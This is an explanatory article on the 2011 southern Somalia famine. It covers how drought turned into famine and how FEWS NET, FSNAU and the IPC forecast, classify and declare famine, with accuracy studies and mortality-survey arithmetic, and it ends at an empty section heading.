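# Famine early warning and the delayed response to the 2011 Somalia famine

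## Southern Somalia in 2010 and how drought becomes famine

The 2011 famine in southern Somalia killed about 258,000 people and followed eleven months of warnings from two organisations. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US funds, forecasts food crises. The Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit for Somalia (FSNAU), which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization runs, surveys food supply, nutrition and deaths. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors between August 2010 and July 2011. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) dates a specific warning of Famine to March 2011.

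On 20 July 2011 the UN declared Famine in two areas of the south. Famine with a capital letter is a formal classification based on thresholds for lack of food, acute malnutrition and deaths. By the day of the declaration, donors had given $309 million to that year's consolidated appeal, the joint request that UN agencies and charities make for one country. A month later the total was $625 million, on Bailey's figures, which means donors gave more in those four or five weeks than in the previous seven months.

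### The setting

Somalia had had no effective central government since 1991, when warring clans overthrew President Siad Barre and then could not agree on a successor. Somaliland in the north-west and Puntland in the north-east governed themselves in relative calm. The south had a Transitional Federal Government in Mogadishu, backed by foreign troops, but the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab ruled most of the countryside. Al-Shabaab collected taxes there and decided which aid agencies could work.

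Rural life follows two rainy seasons, the Gu from about April to June and the Deyr from October to December, with a dry season after each. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues on FSNAU's nutrition team, divides the rural population into three groups. Pastoralists move with camels, cattle, sheep and goats. Agropastoralists keep some animals but depend more on rain-fed crops, mostly sorghum. Riverine farmers grow maize along the Juba and Shabelle rivers. Townspeople buy what all three produce, so a bad season soon affects them too.

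Southern Somalia had suffered famine before. The UN's declaration in July 2011 was its first for Somalia since 1991–92, according to FEWS NET's *Famine in Somalia* (2012), and the unit that became FSNAU was set up after that earlier famine. In *Hidden dimensions of the Somalia famine*, Majid and McDowell (2012) found that minority groups who lived by settled farming suffered most in both famines. These were chiefly the Rahanweyn, a clan family of low standing, and the Somali Bantu, who fall outside the clan system altogether.

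### From failed rain to death

The Gu rainy season of 2010 was exceptionally good, and the number of people short of food fell. Then the Deyr rains failed during La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that tends to dry out East Africa.

In a drought, a farming household first loses its harvest, both the part it would have eaten and the part it would have sold. Poor households also lose the wages they would have earned weeding and harvesting their better-off neighbours' crops. As local stocks run down, grain prices rise. By March 2011, local grain in Bay, one of the main sorghum regions, cost 136 per cent more than a year earlier, according to FSNAU's *Quarterly Brief* (April 2011). Imports gave little relief because world food and fuel prices were also rising.

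Drought also leaves herders short of food, but it does so through their livestock. When pasture and water run out, animals grow thin and stop producing milk. Families then have to sell animals to pay for trucked water, veterinary drugs and food, just when demand for thin animals is lowest. In the sorghum-growing regions, the price of local cattle fell by 35 per cent in the first quarter of 2011. At lower prices, herders must sell more animals to buy the same amount of grain, which leaves them fewer to breed from if the rains return.

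The Gu rains of 2011 started late and stopped early. In June FSNAU expected about half a normal harvest in the south, but the harvest was 26 per cent of the 1995–2010 average, according to slides that FEWS NET and FSNAU (2011) presented that September. By then many households had used up the savings, credit and livestock that had carried them through the first failed season.

In the next stage, people flee. In the first quarter of 2011, FSNAU recorded drought overtaking fighting as the main cause of displacement in Somalia for the first time. From June, at least 1,300 people a day were reaching the Dadaab refugee camps in Kenya. Many then faced the last stage, the combination of hunger and infection. A badly malnourished child has little defence against measles, cholera or ordinary diarrhoea, which spread fast in crowded camps with dirty water. Nur and colleagues report outbreaks of all three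 across a region with almost no health services. In the Kenyan camps, more Somali children died in therapeutic feeding centres in the first three months of 2011 than in all of 2010.

Drought alone did not cause the famine. Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, compares the Horn of Africa with the American Midwest, which had its own worst drought in six decades a year later. Subsidies and insurance protected American farmers so well that farms made record profits. Somalia had no such protection. It was also at war, and Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, regard the war as the main reason the food crisis became a famine. Maxwell and Majid (2014), in *Another Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia?*, divide the causes into a failure of production (the drought), a failure of markets (the prices) and a failure of response. The failure of response was still avoidable after the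 first two had happened.

### What a day's wage buys

Analysts track this decline through "terms of trade", the amount of grain a household can get for what it sells. They divide a labourer's daily wage, or the price of a herder's goat, by the price of a kilogram of grain.

The ratio of wages to grain prices can collapse even when neither change looks catastrophic by itself. In the Juba valley in May 2011, wages were 22 per cent lower than a year earlier and maize was 80 per cent dearer. A day's wage therefore bought about 57 per cent less maize (0.78 / 1.80 = 0.43), though FSNAU put the fall at 60 per cent. Across the south, a day's wage bought 9 to 11 kg of grain in May 2010 and 3 to 5 kg in May 2011, according to FSNAU's June *Quarterly Brief* (2011).

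Suppose a family eats 80 kg of grain a month. If a day's wage buys 10 kg, the family can feed itself with eight days of work. If it buys only 4 kg, the family needs twenty days of work, which it may not find after a failed harvest. The ratio of wages to grain prices doesn't account for this loss of work, so it understates how badly a labouring family is doing.

FSNAU's April brief shows when the fall happened. The figures are kilograms of local grain for one day's wage.

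| Region | March 2010 | December 2010 | March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juba (maize) | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Shabelle (maize) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sorghum Belt (sorghum) | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| North-west (sorghum) | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The north-west had a good harvest in 2010, and the wage held its value there. In the Sorghum Belt, it had lost half its value by December, seven months before the famine declaration. For comparison, the Food Security Cluster's *Terms of Trade of key commodities* treats a month-to-month change of 15 per cent as large. The wage had not really recovered by August 2011, when FSNAU's *Market Data Update July August 2011* (2011) put a day's wage at 3 to 4 kg.

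In a normal year, a poor household in the best farmland of Bay got 60 per cent of the minimum food it needed from its own crops, 10 per cent from grain bought with wages, and 30 per cent from other sources. In 2011 the crop fell by 80 per cent and wages bought 82 per cent less sorghum, so crops supplied 12 per cent of the minimum and wages about 2 per cent. Even if the other sources had not shrunk, the household could have reached only about 44 per cent of the minimum, and FEWS NET and FSNAU thought they probably had.

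### Time to act, and who could

Unlike an earthquake, a famine develops over months, because households have reserves and use them up one after another. When the rains fail by December, families feel the loss of the harvest from January. Stored grain, animals, credit and help from relatives then carry most families some way into the next season. People start to die in very large numbers only when that season fails too.

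What an organisation can do with the interval depends on its role. FEWS NET and FSNAU collect data, forecast and warn, but they do not run relief programmes. The operating agencies decide whether to respond and with what. These include UN bodies such as the World Food Programme, which delivers food aid, and UNICEF, which works on child nutrition, and charities such as Oxfam and Save the Children. They take their plans to donors, in 2011 mostly Western governments, who decide whether to pay and for which parts. Local authorities decide which agencies can enter. In much of southern Somalia that meant al-Shabaab, which had banned the World Food Programme in 2010 soon after the agency suspended its work there. Any substantial response needed several of these parties to agree at once, and a single refusal could block much of it.

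The early options are fairly simple. One is commercial destocking, which means buying animals from herders before the animals weaken and prices crash. The family gets a decent price and can spend the money on keeping the rest of the herd alive. Somali cattle traders did a harsher version of this for profit in early 2011. FSNAU reports that they bought cattle at "throw-away prices" and set up holding grounds where they fattened them on fodder and water. So the cattle still had value, but most of it went to buyers who had cash in February. Agencies can also bring in fodder, water and veterinary care so that a core breeding herd survives.

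Cash transfers directly address the collapse in terms of trade. If a day's wage no longer buys a day's food, the transfer makes up the difference, and the family does not have to sell its last goats. Cash helps only if traders have grain to sell. In early 2011 the market at Beledweyne, in Hiran region, had no sorghum, though it had maize at a raised price. Some agencies argued for cash during 2011, but Maxwell and Majid found that it was provided on a large scale only after the famine declaration.

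Nutrition support means finding thin children early and treating them with therapeutic food before infection sets in. Somalia had nutrition support throughout the crisis, but on a small scale. Outpatient programmes for severely malnourished children reached 7,500 a month in early 2011 and 9,000 a month by August, when Nur and colleagues put the number of such children at 190,000.

Most of these measures are also useful only for a limited time. Seed has to arrive before the rain, and fodder has to arrive while pasture is scarce. Bailey cites evaluations of earlier droughts in the Horn in which agencies delivered fodder to herders whose pastures were already recovering.

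### "Someone to cry to"

For most of the first half of 2011, the help that reached people came from other Somalis. In *Facing famine*, Maxwell, Majid and colleagues (2016) drew on 260 interviews, mostly with people who had lived through the famine, and concluded that how well a household survived depended most on its social connections. Respondents in every area spoke of having, or not having, "someone to cry to". Ideally this was a relative in a town or abroad whose income did not depend on the same rain as the household's.

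The interviews suggest three overlapping circles of obligation. The innermost is close family, who send regular remittances, and a household with a son or daughter earning outside the rural economy was likely to survive. The second is extended family, sub-clan and neighbours, who share food, give alms and extend credit at the shop. This circle can support one family that has bad luck, but when every member loses the same harvest there is soon nothing left to share, and in 2011 this support collapsed suddenly in some areas. People then turned to a third circle of distant clansmen, acquaintances and "big people" whom they might never have met.

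Whether anyone answered a call for help depended heavily on the clan. In the central regions, one well-connected clan appealed first to its members in Mogadishu, one of whom gave $200,000, and then to its diaspora, which sent more than $1 million in three months. A member in Britain said the deaths stopped before the rains came. The Jiddo, cattle herders of Lower Shabelle, had owned many animals but had few members living elsewhere; one elder counted 20 in the United States and three in Britain. A Jiddo herder described waiting for rain until his last cow died, then taking his wife and three children to the town of Qorioley, where his relatives were already supporting many others.

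Connections also put outsiders at a disadvantage. Most of the displaced people in Mogadishu were Rahanweyn or Bantu, but members of the city's dominant clan controlled most of the aid. One Bantu respondent said that food arrived at the camp every day, but that once someone had taken the photographs, the camp's owner, businesspeople and charity staff took back four-fifths of it.

These are survivors' memories, gathered one to three years later, and Maxwell and colleagues offer their conclusions as working hypotheses. Early in 2011 conditions looked worst in the central regions, but famine struck further south. One hypothesis, which bears on the forecasts, is that the central regions may have avoided famine because their clans were better connected, though nobody has confirmed this.

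Relatives abroad could also be slow to respond. One admitted that he took the first calls for the usual stories told to get money. Still, the widespread search for distant benefactors began in May or early June, six to eight weeks before the UN declared famine. Maxwell and colleagues think that monitoring such changes could improve early warning. Doing so would mean asking people about their clan, a politically charged subject that most information systems leave out.

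## How famine is forecast

Early warning systems developed around rain, crops and prices, which are much easier to measure than whether a family has a relative it can call. *Five levels of famine prevention* traces the idea back to the Indian Famine Codes of the late nineteenth century. Modern systems followed the mid-1970s drought in the Sahel. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up FEWS NET in 1985, after famines in Ethiopia and elsewhere in East and West Africa, because it needed to know where to send food aid months before people began to starve. FEWS NET (2025) attributes its success to combining satellite images, then a new technology, with local knowledge of how people make a living and what can go wrong.

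### From data to a map

FEWS NET's analysts divide a country into livelihood zones, areas where people get food and income in similar ways, and describe what a poor household in each zone lives on in a normal year. They can then work out how much food poor households will lose in a drought, as FEWS NET and FSNAU did for the Bay region in 2011.

Analysts get evidence about the current year at different times. Sea temperatures give the most notice, because La Niña and its warm counterpart, El Niño, change the odds of a wet or dry season and can be detected before it begins. Once the season starts, satellites show how much rain has fallen and how green the vegetation is. Market monitors report grain prices, livestock prices and wages. Harvest assessments and nutrition surveys are the most direct evidence, but they come late, because surveys detect widespread malnutrition only after children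 have become thin. To track conflict and displacement, analysts rely on records of violent incidents, UN counts of displaced people and local informants.

Early warning systems don't routinely collect water prices or survey households about their access to water, although a failed well can kill livestock and drive people from their homes before food runs out. Veness, Balfour and colleagues (2025) reported this gap in *Humanitarian management of drought needs better water security data*, for which they interviewed 42 experts during the Horn of Africa drought of 2020–24.

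FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* sets out eight steps. Analysts choose an area and a period, classify how hungry people are now, and write down their assumptions about the next eight months. They work out how those assumptions would affect poor households' income and food, then classify the households and the area as a whole. Last, they list events that could change the outcome. FEWS NET describes a projection as essentially an "if-then" statement, and it does not commit anyone to act. Because the assumptions are in writing, a reader can later see which one was wrong. A science team also checks the rainfall assumptions every month against new observations, according to Agrilinks' *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning*.

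The resulting map gives each area a phase on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale of hunger. Phase 3 is Crisis, Phase 4 is Emergency and Phase 5 is Famine. FEWS NET publishes one map for roughly the next four months and another for the four after that. It issues full outlooks in February, June and October, with shorter updates in between.

FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), its June outlook for Somalia, shows how much a forecast can depend on its assumption about food aid. Analysts count only aid that agencies have planned and are likely to fund and deliver. Nobody had shared plans for the period after July, so the outlook assumed little or no aid until January. It projected that 6.0 to 6.99 million people would need food assistance at the peak in late 2026. If donors had unexpectedly funded a large programme,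 the projection would have been too pessimistic even if the analysts had judged rain and prices correctly.

The map shows only the most likely outcome, which is rarely Famine, even in a very bad year. FEWS NET therefore issues a separate warning for areas at "risk of Famine". FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2023) defines these as areas where Famine is not the expected outcome but would be likely under another scenario that has a "moderate" chance of happening. A low chance doesn't qualify, because the Horn of Africa would otherwise be under permanent warning for drought.

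In the June 2026 outlook, the most likely scenario was flooding in low-lying areas from October, as in 2023, with Emergency conditions in many farming areas of the south. The alternative was flooding as severe and widespread as in 1997 or 2019, which would probably lead to Famine by January. FEWS NET's guidance doesn't give a probability for "moderate", so a donor can't tell whether the warning means a one-in-three chance or a one-in-ten chance.

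### One forecast in numbers

FEWS NET's *Interpreting March-May seasonal forecasts for the Eastern Horn of Africa* (2012), published when southern Somalia had only just emerged from famine, shows how analysts use ocean conditions to make assumptions about rainfall.

The March–May rains bring 50 to 60 per cent of the year's total in many parts of the region, and they had become less reliable. Six of the eight poor seasons since 1979 had come since 2000, or one year in two. La Niña was present but fading. It had previously had little effect on these rains, but the central Pacific had grown cooler relative to the western Pacific, and this contrast seemed to be strengthening La Niña's drying effect on East Africa. Forecasters also looked for similar years and chose 1989 and 2001, when parts of southern and central Somalia were drier than average. The regional climate centre, ICPAC, published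 a consensus forecast that below-average rain was more likely than usual in the east of the region.

FEWS NET could not estimate a harvest from the phrase "more likely than usual", so it used the Forecast Interpretation Tool, a US Geological Survey program, to convert the forecast into a range of rainfall totals. The middle of the range was 90 per cent of the long-term average, which FEWS NET took as its most likely scenario. The chance of rainfall below 70 per cent of the average was 1 in 6. For the worst case, FEWS NET assumed 50 to 70 per cent.

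Suppose a place normally gets 200 mm of rain from March to May. In the most likely scenario, it would get 180 mm, and in the worst case 100 to 140 mm. FEWS NET also estimated that a poor season was 30 per cent more likely than in a normal year. If "poor" means less than 70 per cent of average, the usual chance is about 1 in 8 (0.167 / 1.3 = 0.128), and the evidence from the oceans would have raised it to 1 in 6. FEWS NET called the forecast relatively weak.

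The analysts then worked out what each amount of rain would do in each zone of southern Somalia.

| Zone | 90% of average rain | 50–70% of average rain |
|---|---|---|
| Herding areas | Pasture and water about average | Many newborn lambs and kids die, less milk, longer treks to water |
| Rain-fed farms in Bay and Shabelle | Harvest near average | Harvest well below average, less farm work, lower wages |
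| Rain-fed farms in Hiran, Bakool, Gedo and Juba | Less planting, smaller harvest | Harvest well below average, less farm work, lower wages |
| Farms on the Juba river | Late rain helps the off-season maize harvest | No major loss if the July–August showers are average |
| Farms on the Shabelle river | Enough water for crops | Depends on rain in the Ethiopian highlands |

A rainfall forecast alone would not show how a poor season affects herders and farmers differently. Herders could cope with a slightly dry season because the rains of late 2011 had restored their pasture. Farmers in Bay and Shabelle mostly sow early, into dry soil, so a late start to the rains harms them less.

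FEWS NET concluded that a mediocre season would slow the recovery without doing much damage, and it advised agencies to make contingency plans for a worse one. Its worst case for 2012 looks too mild, because the March–May 2011 season had been worse than that in much of Bakool, Gedo and Juba, where less than half the average rain fell.

March 2012 was then much drier than average in many areas. IRI's *Climate and Food Security in the Horn of Africa* (2012) records that FEWS NET now expected the whole season to be poor and called on agencies to start protecting livelihoods and food supplies immediately. About a month earlier, FEWS NET's advice had been to plan.

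### Why forecasters seldom predict deaths

The 2012 scenarios cover rain, harvests, wages and milk, but none of them estimates how many people would die. FEWS NET's outlooks today project hunger and the number of people who will need help, but they also give no death toll. FEWS NET's *Integrating Acute Malnutrition and Mortality into Scenario Development* (2018) does give analysts guidance on mortality. A projection of Famine implies a very high death rate, because deaths are part of the definition, but the number of deaths also depends on how long an area stays past the threshold, which can be a few weeks or half a year.

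Forecasters have good reasons not to predict how many people will die. The death toll depends on whether cholera gets into a camp, whether fighting closes a road and whether aid arrives in time. The forecast is itself meant to speed up aid, so if a forecaster predicts 100,000 deaths and donors respond in time, the prediction will look greatly exaggerated.

Deaths are also hard to measure, even after the fact. *Anatomy of a famine* (Day 2026) describes a 2017 survey in Ayod County, South Sudan. The first result, which excluded deaths from injury, was 2.03 deaths per 10,000 people per day, just above the famine threshold of 2. The final report gave 1.89, just below it, after the survey team extended the period covered from 107 to 126 days. Day attributes the whole drop to the extra days, which added no deaths and so diluted the rate. But dilution alone would have lowered the rate to about 1.72,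 so something else probably changed too. The margin of error on the final figure ran from 1.26 to 2.84, so the rate could have been on either side of the threshold. Forecasters working six months ahead have little hope of settling a question that a survey on the ground could not.

### How often the projections are right

FEWS NET regards its warnings of 2010–11 as notable for their timeliness and quality, but one case can't show how reliable the method is. Researchers test it by comparing each projection with FEWS NET's later assessment of the same period. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) did this for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 and found 84 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply as hunger became more severe, and projections overestimated hunger more often than they underestimated it. *Five levels of famine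 prevention* puts accuracy for Famine itself at only 29 per cent and suggests that some Famine forecasts may have prompted the aid that kept them from coming true.

The overall figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because most places stay in the same phase most of the time. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) compared FEWS NET's projections for the next few months with a rule that repeats the last assessment. Across 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 onwards, FEWS NET was right about 78 per cent of the time and the rule about 76 per cent.

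A lead of two percentage points is very small for an organisation with analysts in more than 20 countries. Still, a rule that repeats the last assessment can never predict a change, and predicting changes is the purpose of early warning. A fairer test would score only the places where the phase changed.

Accuracy also varies widely between countries. In Uganda, where people are usually in Phase 1, FEWS NET was right about 92 per cent of the time. The two worst results were in Somalia, at 57 per cent, and South Sudan, at 60 per cent. Bertetti and colleagues blame much of the South Sudanese error on fighting, which can break out with little notice. In Somalia, one of the worst failures came in late 2019, when forecasters badly misjudged the rain and a long drought ended in flash floods. Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *How accurate is food security early warning?*, studied Ethiopia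 from 2011 to 2017 and found that the projections were mostly accurate but did not improve over that period. Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the analysis to the rest of the Horn in 2020 and traced most of the error to climate disasters and conflict.

The IPC is also a partnership of 16 organisations that publishes its own projections on the same scale. FEWS NET's analysts make their projections independently, whereas the IPC's working groups, which include governments, UN agencies and charities, have to agree on theirs. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of projections for each district of Somalia from 2017 to 2025.

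| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lead time | 4–8 months | 2–5 months |
| Projections tested | 24 | 12 |
| Correct phase | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |

The IPC was slightly more accurate, but most of its projections looked less far ahead, so this doesn't show that its method is better. Nearly all the wrong projections were off by a single phase. But when either organisation projected Crisis or Emergency, it was right less than half the time, and districts projected to be in Emergency turned out to be in a less severe phase more often than in Emergency. The biggest errors came towards the end of major droughts or just after them, when analysts expected the hunger to last longer than it did.

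In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET also projected Emergency or Famine more often than the IPC did, for 20 to 30 per cent of months compared with 10 per cent or less. Their assessments of current hunger, however, were almost identical on average. Seyffer and colleagues consider FEWS NET's caution reasonable for a body whose job is to warn, though acting on warnings that don't come true costs money.

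All these percentages are imperfect measures of accuracy. Researchers compare each organisation's projections with its own later assessments, so an error that FEWS NET or the IPC makes both times counts as a success. Aid that arrives unexpectedly makes a sound projection look too pessimistic. The studies also score only the most likely scenario, which leaves out the "risk of Famine" warnings.

Forecasters can also err in both directions in a single season. In February 2026, FEWS NET expected average Gu rains in Somalia (*High needs expected through September despite anticipated average gu rains*, 2026), but they were below average. By May, about 6 million people were in Crisis or worse, compared with the 5.5 million the IPC had projected, according to Citizen Digital's *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026). In April, FEWS NET had warned that poor rains could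 lead to Famine (*Bay Bakool agropastoral areas face risk of Famine if gu rains underperform*, 2026). Famine had not occurred by June, and FEWS NET expected even a poor harvest to prevent it for the next few months.

### What machine learning adds

Machine-learning forecasters train a model on past rainfall, prices, conflict and similar data to predict the phase directly. Much early work was less ambitious. *On the forecastability of food insecurity* (2023) points out that several models estimate present hunger in places without surveys, which is useful but isn't a forecast. *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023) searches news reports for warning signs and uses FEWS NET's classifications for 37 countries as its record of past hunger.

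The most relevant comparison is a model that Busker and colleagues published in 2024. It predicts IPC phases up to 12 months ahead, compared with eight months for FEWS NET. Seyffer and colleagues report that it performed about as well as FEWS NET in areas that depend on herding or on a mixture of herding and crops. Matching FEWS NET without needing a team of analysts for every forecast is an achievement, but a limited one, because FEWS NET is only slightly more accurate than repeating the last assessment.

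*A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset for comprehensive analysis and predictive modeling* (Machefer et al., 2025) combines IPC and FEWS NET phases with the World Food Programme's measures of what households eat and how they cope, giving modellers a monthly record for training their models. Somalia's government already uses statistical modelling to flag districts at risk. The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Somalia Joint Monitoring Report Issue 4* (2025) lists 41 critical and 61 heightened alerts for November 2025, and estimates that 1.73 million people lived in areas at risk of Emergency or worse. So far, the models' advantages in speed and in forecasting further ahead are clearer than any gain in accuracy.

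One obstacle for forecasting models is their training data. Day argues that models trained on IPC phases "essentially predict expert judgments rather than objectively measurable realities". If the experts expected droughts to last longer than they did, and later assessments shared the mistake, the model will learn it too. Famine is also so rare that a model has few examples to learn from. Even among projections of Phase 4 or above for Somalia, fewer than 3 per cent were for Famine.

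War makes both problems worse. Last month's prices and rainfall may show no sign of a sudden offensive. Once the fighting starts, it keeps surveyors out of the places where people are hungriest, so forecasters lack current data for the model and, later, a reliable record of the episode to train it on.

Day proposes a different kind of model, a map of 21 factors such as flooding, conflict and cholera, with 74 weighted links between them. When applied to Ayod, it indicated famine-like conditions from March to June 2017, although the IPC never classified the county as in Famine. This result is only suggestive because Day tested the method on one county and, despite using data from the time, chose the factors and weights years later, knowing how the crisis had ended.

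### One funder

Analysts and models both need a steady supply of data. At FEWS NET, private contractors collected this data, and the US government alone paid them. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and ordered work to stop, and FEWS NET went offline. Aid agencies lost its new forecasts, website and data archive. Alex de Waal, head of the World Peace Foundation at Tufts University, told NPR (2025) that it was like running a hospital after all the X-ray machines had shut down.

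The IPC continued, but agencies couldn't simply use its projections in place of FEWS NET's. Some had tied the release of money to FEWS NET's projections. The IPC projects Emergency much less often in Somalia, so the same rule would release money less often with IPC data.

FEWS NET relaunched its website in June 2025 with a global update and promised to restore regular reporting over the following months. Its teams still had to fill data gaps from the months when work had stopped. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* reports that the contractors restarted gradually and that the State Department was to take over management from USAID, which the administration was dismantling. In August, food security specialists told Michigan Public (2025) that they still had doubts about the quality of the revived system.

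By 2026 FEWS NET was again publishing full outlooks. In the middle of that year it projected that 115 to 125 million people would need food assistance in the countries where it works (FEWS NET, 2026). In August it stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. Rajiv Shah, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, calculated that this removed information on 38.1 million people facing Crisis or worse (*Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation*).

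The United States had already cut its aid to all three countries. In NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down, then reopened* (2026), Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, said the administration didn't want its own forecasters to document the damage. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. On 31 August it said reporting on the three countries would resume in September. FEWS NET had also published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn.

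Konyndyk's charge is hard to prove, but the department that decides how much aid to give also decides which countries get a forecast, which is a conflict of interest whether or not he is right. The IPC has more backers, but governments take part in its analyses, and some are reluctant to admit a famine at home. It kept reporting on Somalia through the autumn of 2026. In September it projected that displaced people around Baidoa, the main town in Bay, would be at risk of Famine in a plausible worst case, and in November IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) reported that this risk was receding.

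## How famine is classified and declared

An area's IPC phase is the most severe one that at least 20 per cent of its households have reached, so a district can be in Phase 3 even if 80 per cent of its households are eating normally. In 2011 FEWS NET and FSNAU described the phases roughly as follows, though Phases 3 and 4 had longer names then.

| Phase | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | More than 80% of households meet their basic food needs in the usual ways |
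| 2 | Stressed | At least 20% eat just enough, but can't also afford to protect their livelihoods |
| 3 | Crisis | At least 20% have large gaps in what they eat, or avoid them only by selling things they live from |
| 4 | Emergency | At least 20% have extreme gaps, with very high malnutrition and extra deaths, or have lost most of what they live from |
| 5 | Famine | At least 20% have an extreme lack of food, and malnutrition and deaths are both past fixed thresholds |

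An area has to meet three conditions to reach Phase 5. At least 20 per cent of households must have an extreme lack of food. More than 30 per cent of young children must be acutely malnourished, meaning they are too thin for their height or have swelling caused by severe malnutrition. The crude death rate, for people of all ages, must exceed 2 per 10,000 per day. Households can starve in an area that doesn't meet all three conditions. As RTÉ explains, the IPC can still find that these households are in catastrophic conditions, but it applies the Famine label only to areas.

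The famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people per day means 100 deaths a day in an area of 500,000 people, or 9,000 in 90 days. In *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated that the death rate there without the crisis would have been 0.5 to 0.8 per 10,000 per day, or 25 to 40 deaths a day in an area with the same population. At the threshold, hunger and the diseases that come with it therefore kill another 60 to 75 people a day.

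Classifying a famine and declaring one are separate acts. In 2011 FSNAU and FEWS NET classified the famine, and the UN announced it at a press conference. A declaration works through publicity and doesn't legally oblige anyone to send food or money. Officials hoped this one would draw the world's attention to the Horn of Africa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. declares famine in southern Somalia* (2011).

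### How surveyors measure a death rate

Somalia doesn't systematically register deaths, so surveyors have to ask families about them. They choose clusters of households at random across a livelihood zone. At each home they ask how many people live there and how many have died in the past 90 days. Longer questionnaires also cover births and people who joined or left the household. Analysts then divide the number of deaths by the total number of days lived by everyone in the sample.

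Suppose a survey covers 600 households of six people, or 3,600 people. Over 90 days, that is 324,000 person-days, and the Famine threshold is about 65 deaths. Five deaths more or fewer would change the rate by about 0.15 per 10,000 people per day, enough to change the result in a place near the threshold. The 82 surveys that Checchi and Robinson re-analysed were similar in size, at about 630 households each. The method also misses families in which everyone has died or fled, because nobody is left at home to interview.

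The 90-day recall period can delay a famine declaration until after many people have died. Suppose the death rate in the same area of 500,000 people jumps overnight from 0.7, the median Nur and colleagues give for southern Somalia, to 3. A survey the next day would find almost no change, because 89 of the 90 days it covers were normal. The average wouldn't reach 2 until the 51st day. By then about 7,650 people would have died, compared with about 1,800 in 51 ordinary days. Surveyors would still have to finish their interviews, and analysts would have to check the data, before famine could be declared.

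The death rate is also usually the last of the three conditions to be met, because people first run out of food, then grow thin, then die. When the UN extended the declaration on 3 August, FSNAU's *Famine declared in three new areas of Southern Somalia* (2011) noted that food access in those areas had passed the threshold "earlier this year". A FEWS NET adviser told the American broadcaster PRI (2013) that food access and malnutrition had crossed their thresholds by May and June 2011. But FEWS NET could not classify a famine without evidence on deaths.

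### The surveys of July and August 2011

Fighting and restrictions on movement forced FSNAU to manage its survey teams remotely. Its July surveys covered most of the south, and on 14 July the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began helping to analyse the results. The UN declared Famine six days later, so analysing the results and making the declaration caused very little of the delay.

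CDC's *Malnutrition and Mortality* (2011) covers the 15 zones for which analysts had checked the data by 1 August. Malnutrition was above 30 per cent in 11 zones, and the death rate was above 2 per 10,000 people per day in four. Only three zones exceeded both thresholds. In the table below, the death rates come from Checchi and Robinson's re-analysis and differ slightly from the figures published at the time. The malnutrition rates come from FEWS NET and FSNAU.

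| Population | Malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 per day, July | August | Famine declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Shabelle, river farmers | 28.7% (July) | 6.08 | no survey | 20 July |
| Lower Shabelle, agropastoralists | 40.6% (July) | 4.29 | no survey | 20 July |
| Afgoye, displaced people | 40.7% (July) | 4.33 | 4.10 | 3 August |
| Mogadishu, displaced people | 39.4% (July) | 4.37 | 5.83 | 3 August |
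| Middle Shabelle, agropastoralists | 35.3% (July) | 2.31 | no survey | 3 August, in two districts |
| Bay, agropastoralists | 58.3% (August) | 1.10 | 2.17 | 5 September |
| Juba, agropastoralists | 34.4% (August) | 1.14 | 1.84 | never |
| Hiran, agropastoralists | 43.2% (July) | 1.54 | no survey | never |

The death rate in Lower Shabelle was so far above the famine threshold that no reasonable margin of error could have changed the result. Among the river farmers, it was three times the threshold, a rate at which a population of 500,000 would lose about 300 people a day. The UN declared Famine in the whole region even though malnutrition among these farmers was 28.7 per cent, just short of the required 30 per cent. That was sensible, since the margin of error ran from 24.4 to 33.5 per cent, but it shows that analysts already used some judgement in applying the thresholds.

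The lower malnutrition figure may partly reflect deaths among the river farmers' children, since some of the thinnest may have died before anyone could measure them. Checchi and Robinson put the death rate among these children at about 16 per 10,000 per day, or roughly one child in seven over 90 days. The child death rates are less certain than the rates for all ages because some interviewers, to save time, recorded how many people lived in a household but not how many were under five. FSNAU later withdrew the child death rates it had published from those surveys, and Checchi and Robinson had to estimate the number of children.

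In Bay, malnutrition reached 55 per cent in the season before the first famine declaration, among the highest levels in the south. But the July survey put the death rate at 1.10 per 10,000 people per day, about half the threshold, so Bay was not classified as in Famine. The August survey put the rate at 2.17, above the threshold. FSNAU's *Famine spreads into Bay Region* (2011) announced the new classification on 5 September, nearly seven weeks after the first declaration.

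The two Bay surveys also give a rough idea of how fast conditions were getting worse. They were about a month apart and each covered 90 days, so they had about 60 days in common. The average rose by 1.07 between them, so the death rate in the newest month must have been about 3.2 higher (3 × 1.07) than in the earliest month, which only the first survey covered. Bay's death rate in the newest month was therefore probably above 3, well over the threshold, while the official figure was only just over it. The margins of error are wide, so the true increase may have been much smaller. Still, when the survey average for a worsening area is just over the threshold, the death rate there has probably been above it for some weeks.

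### Is the standard too strict?

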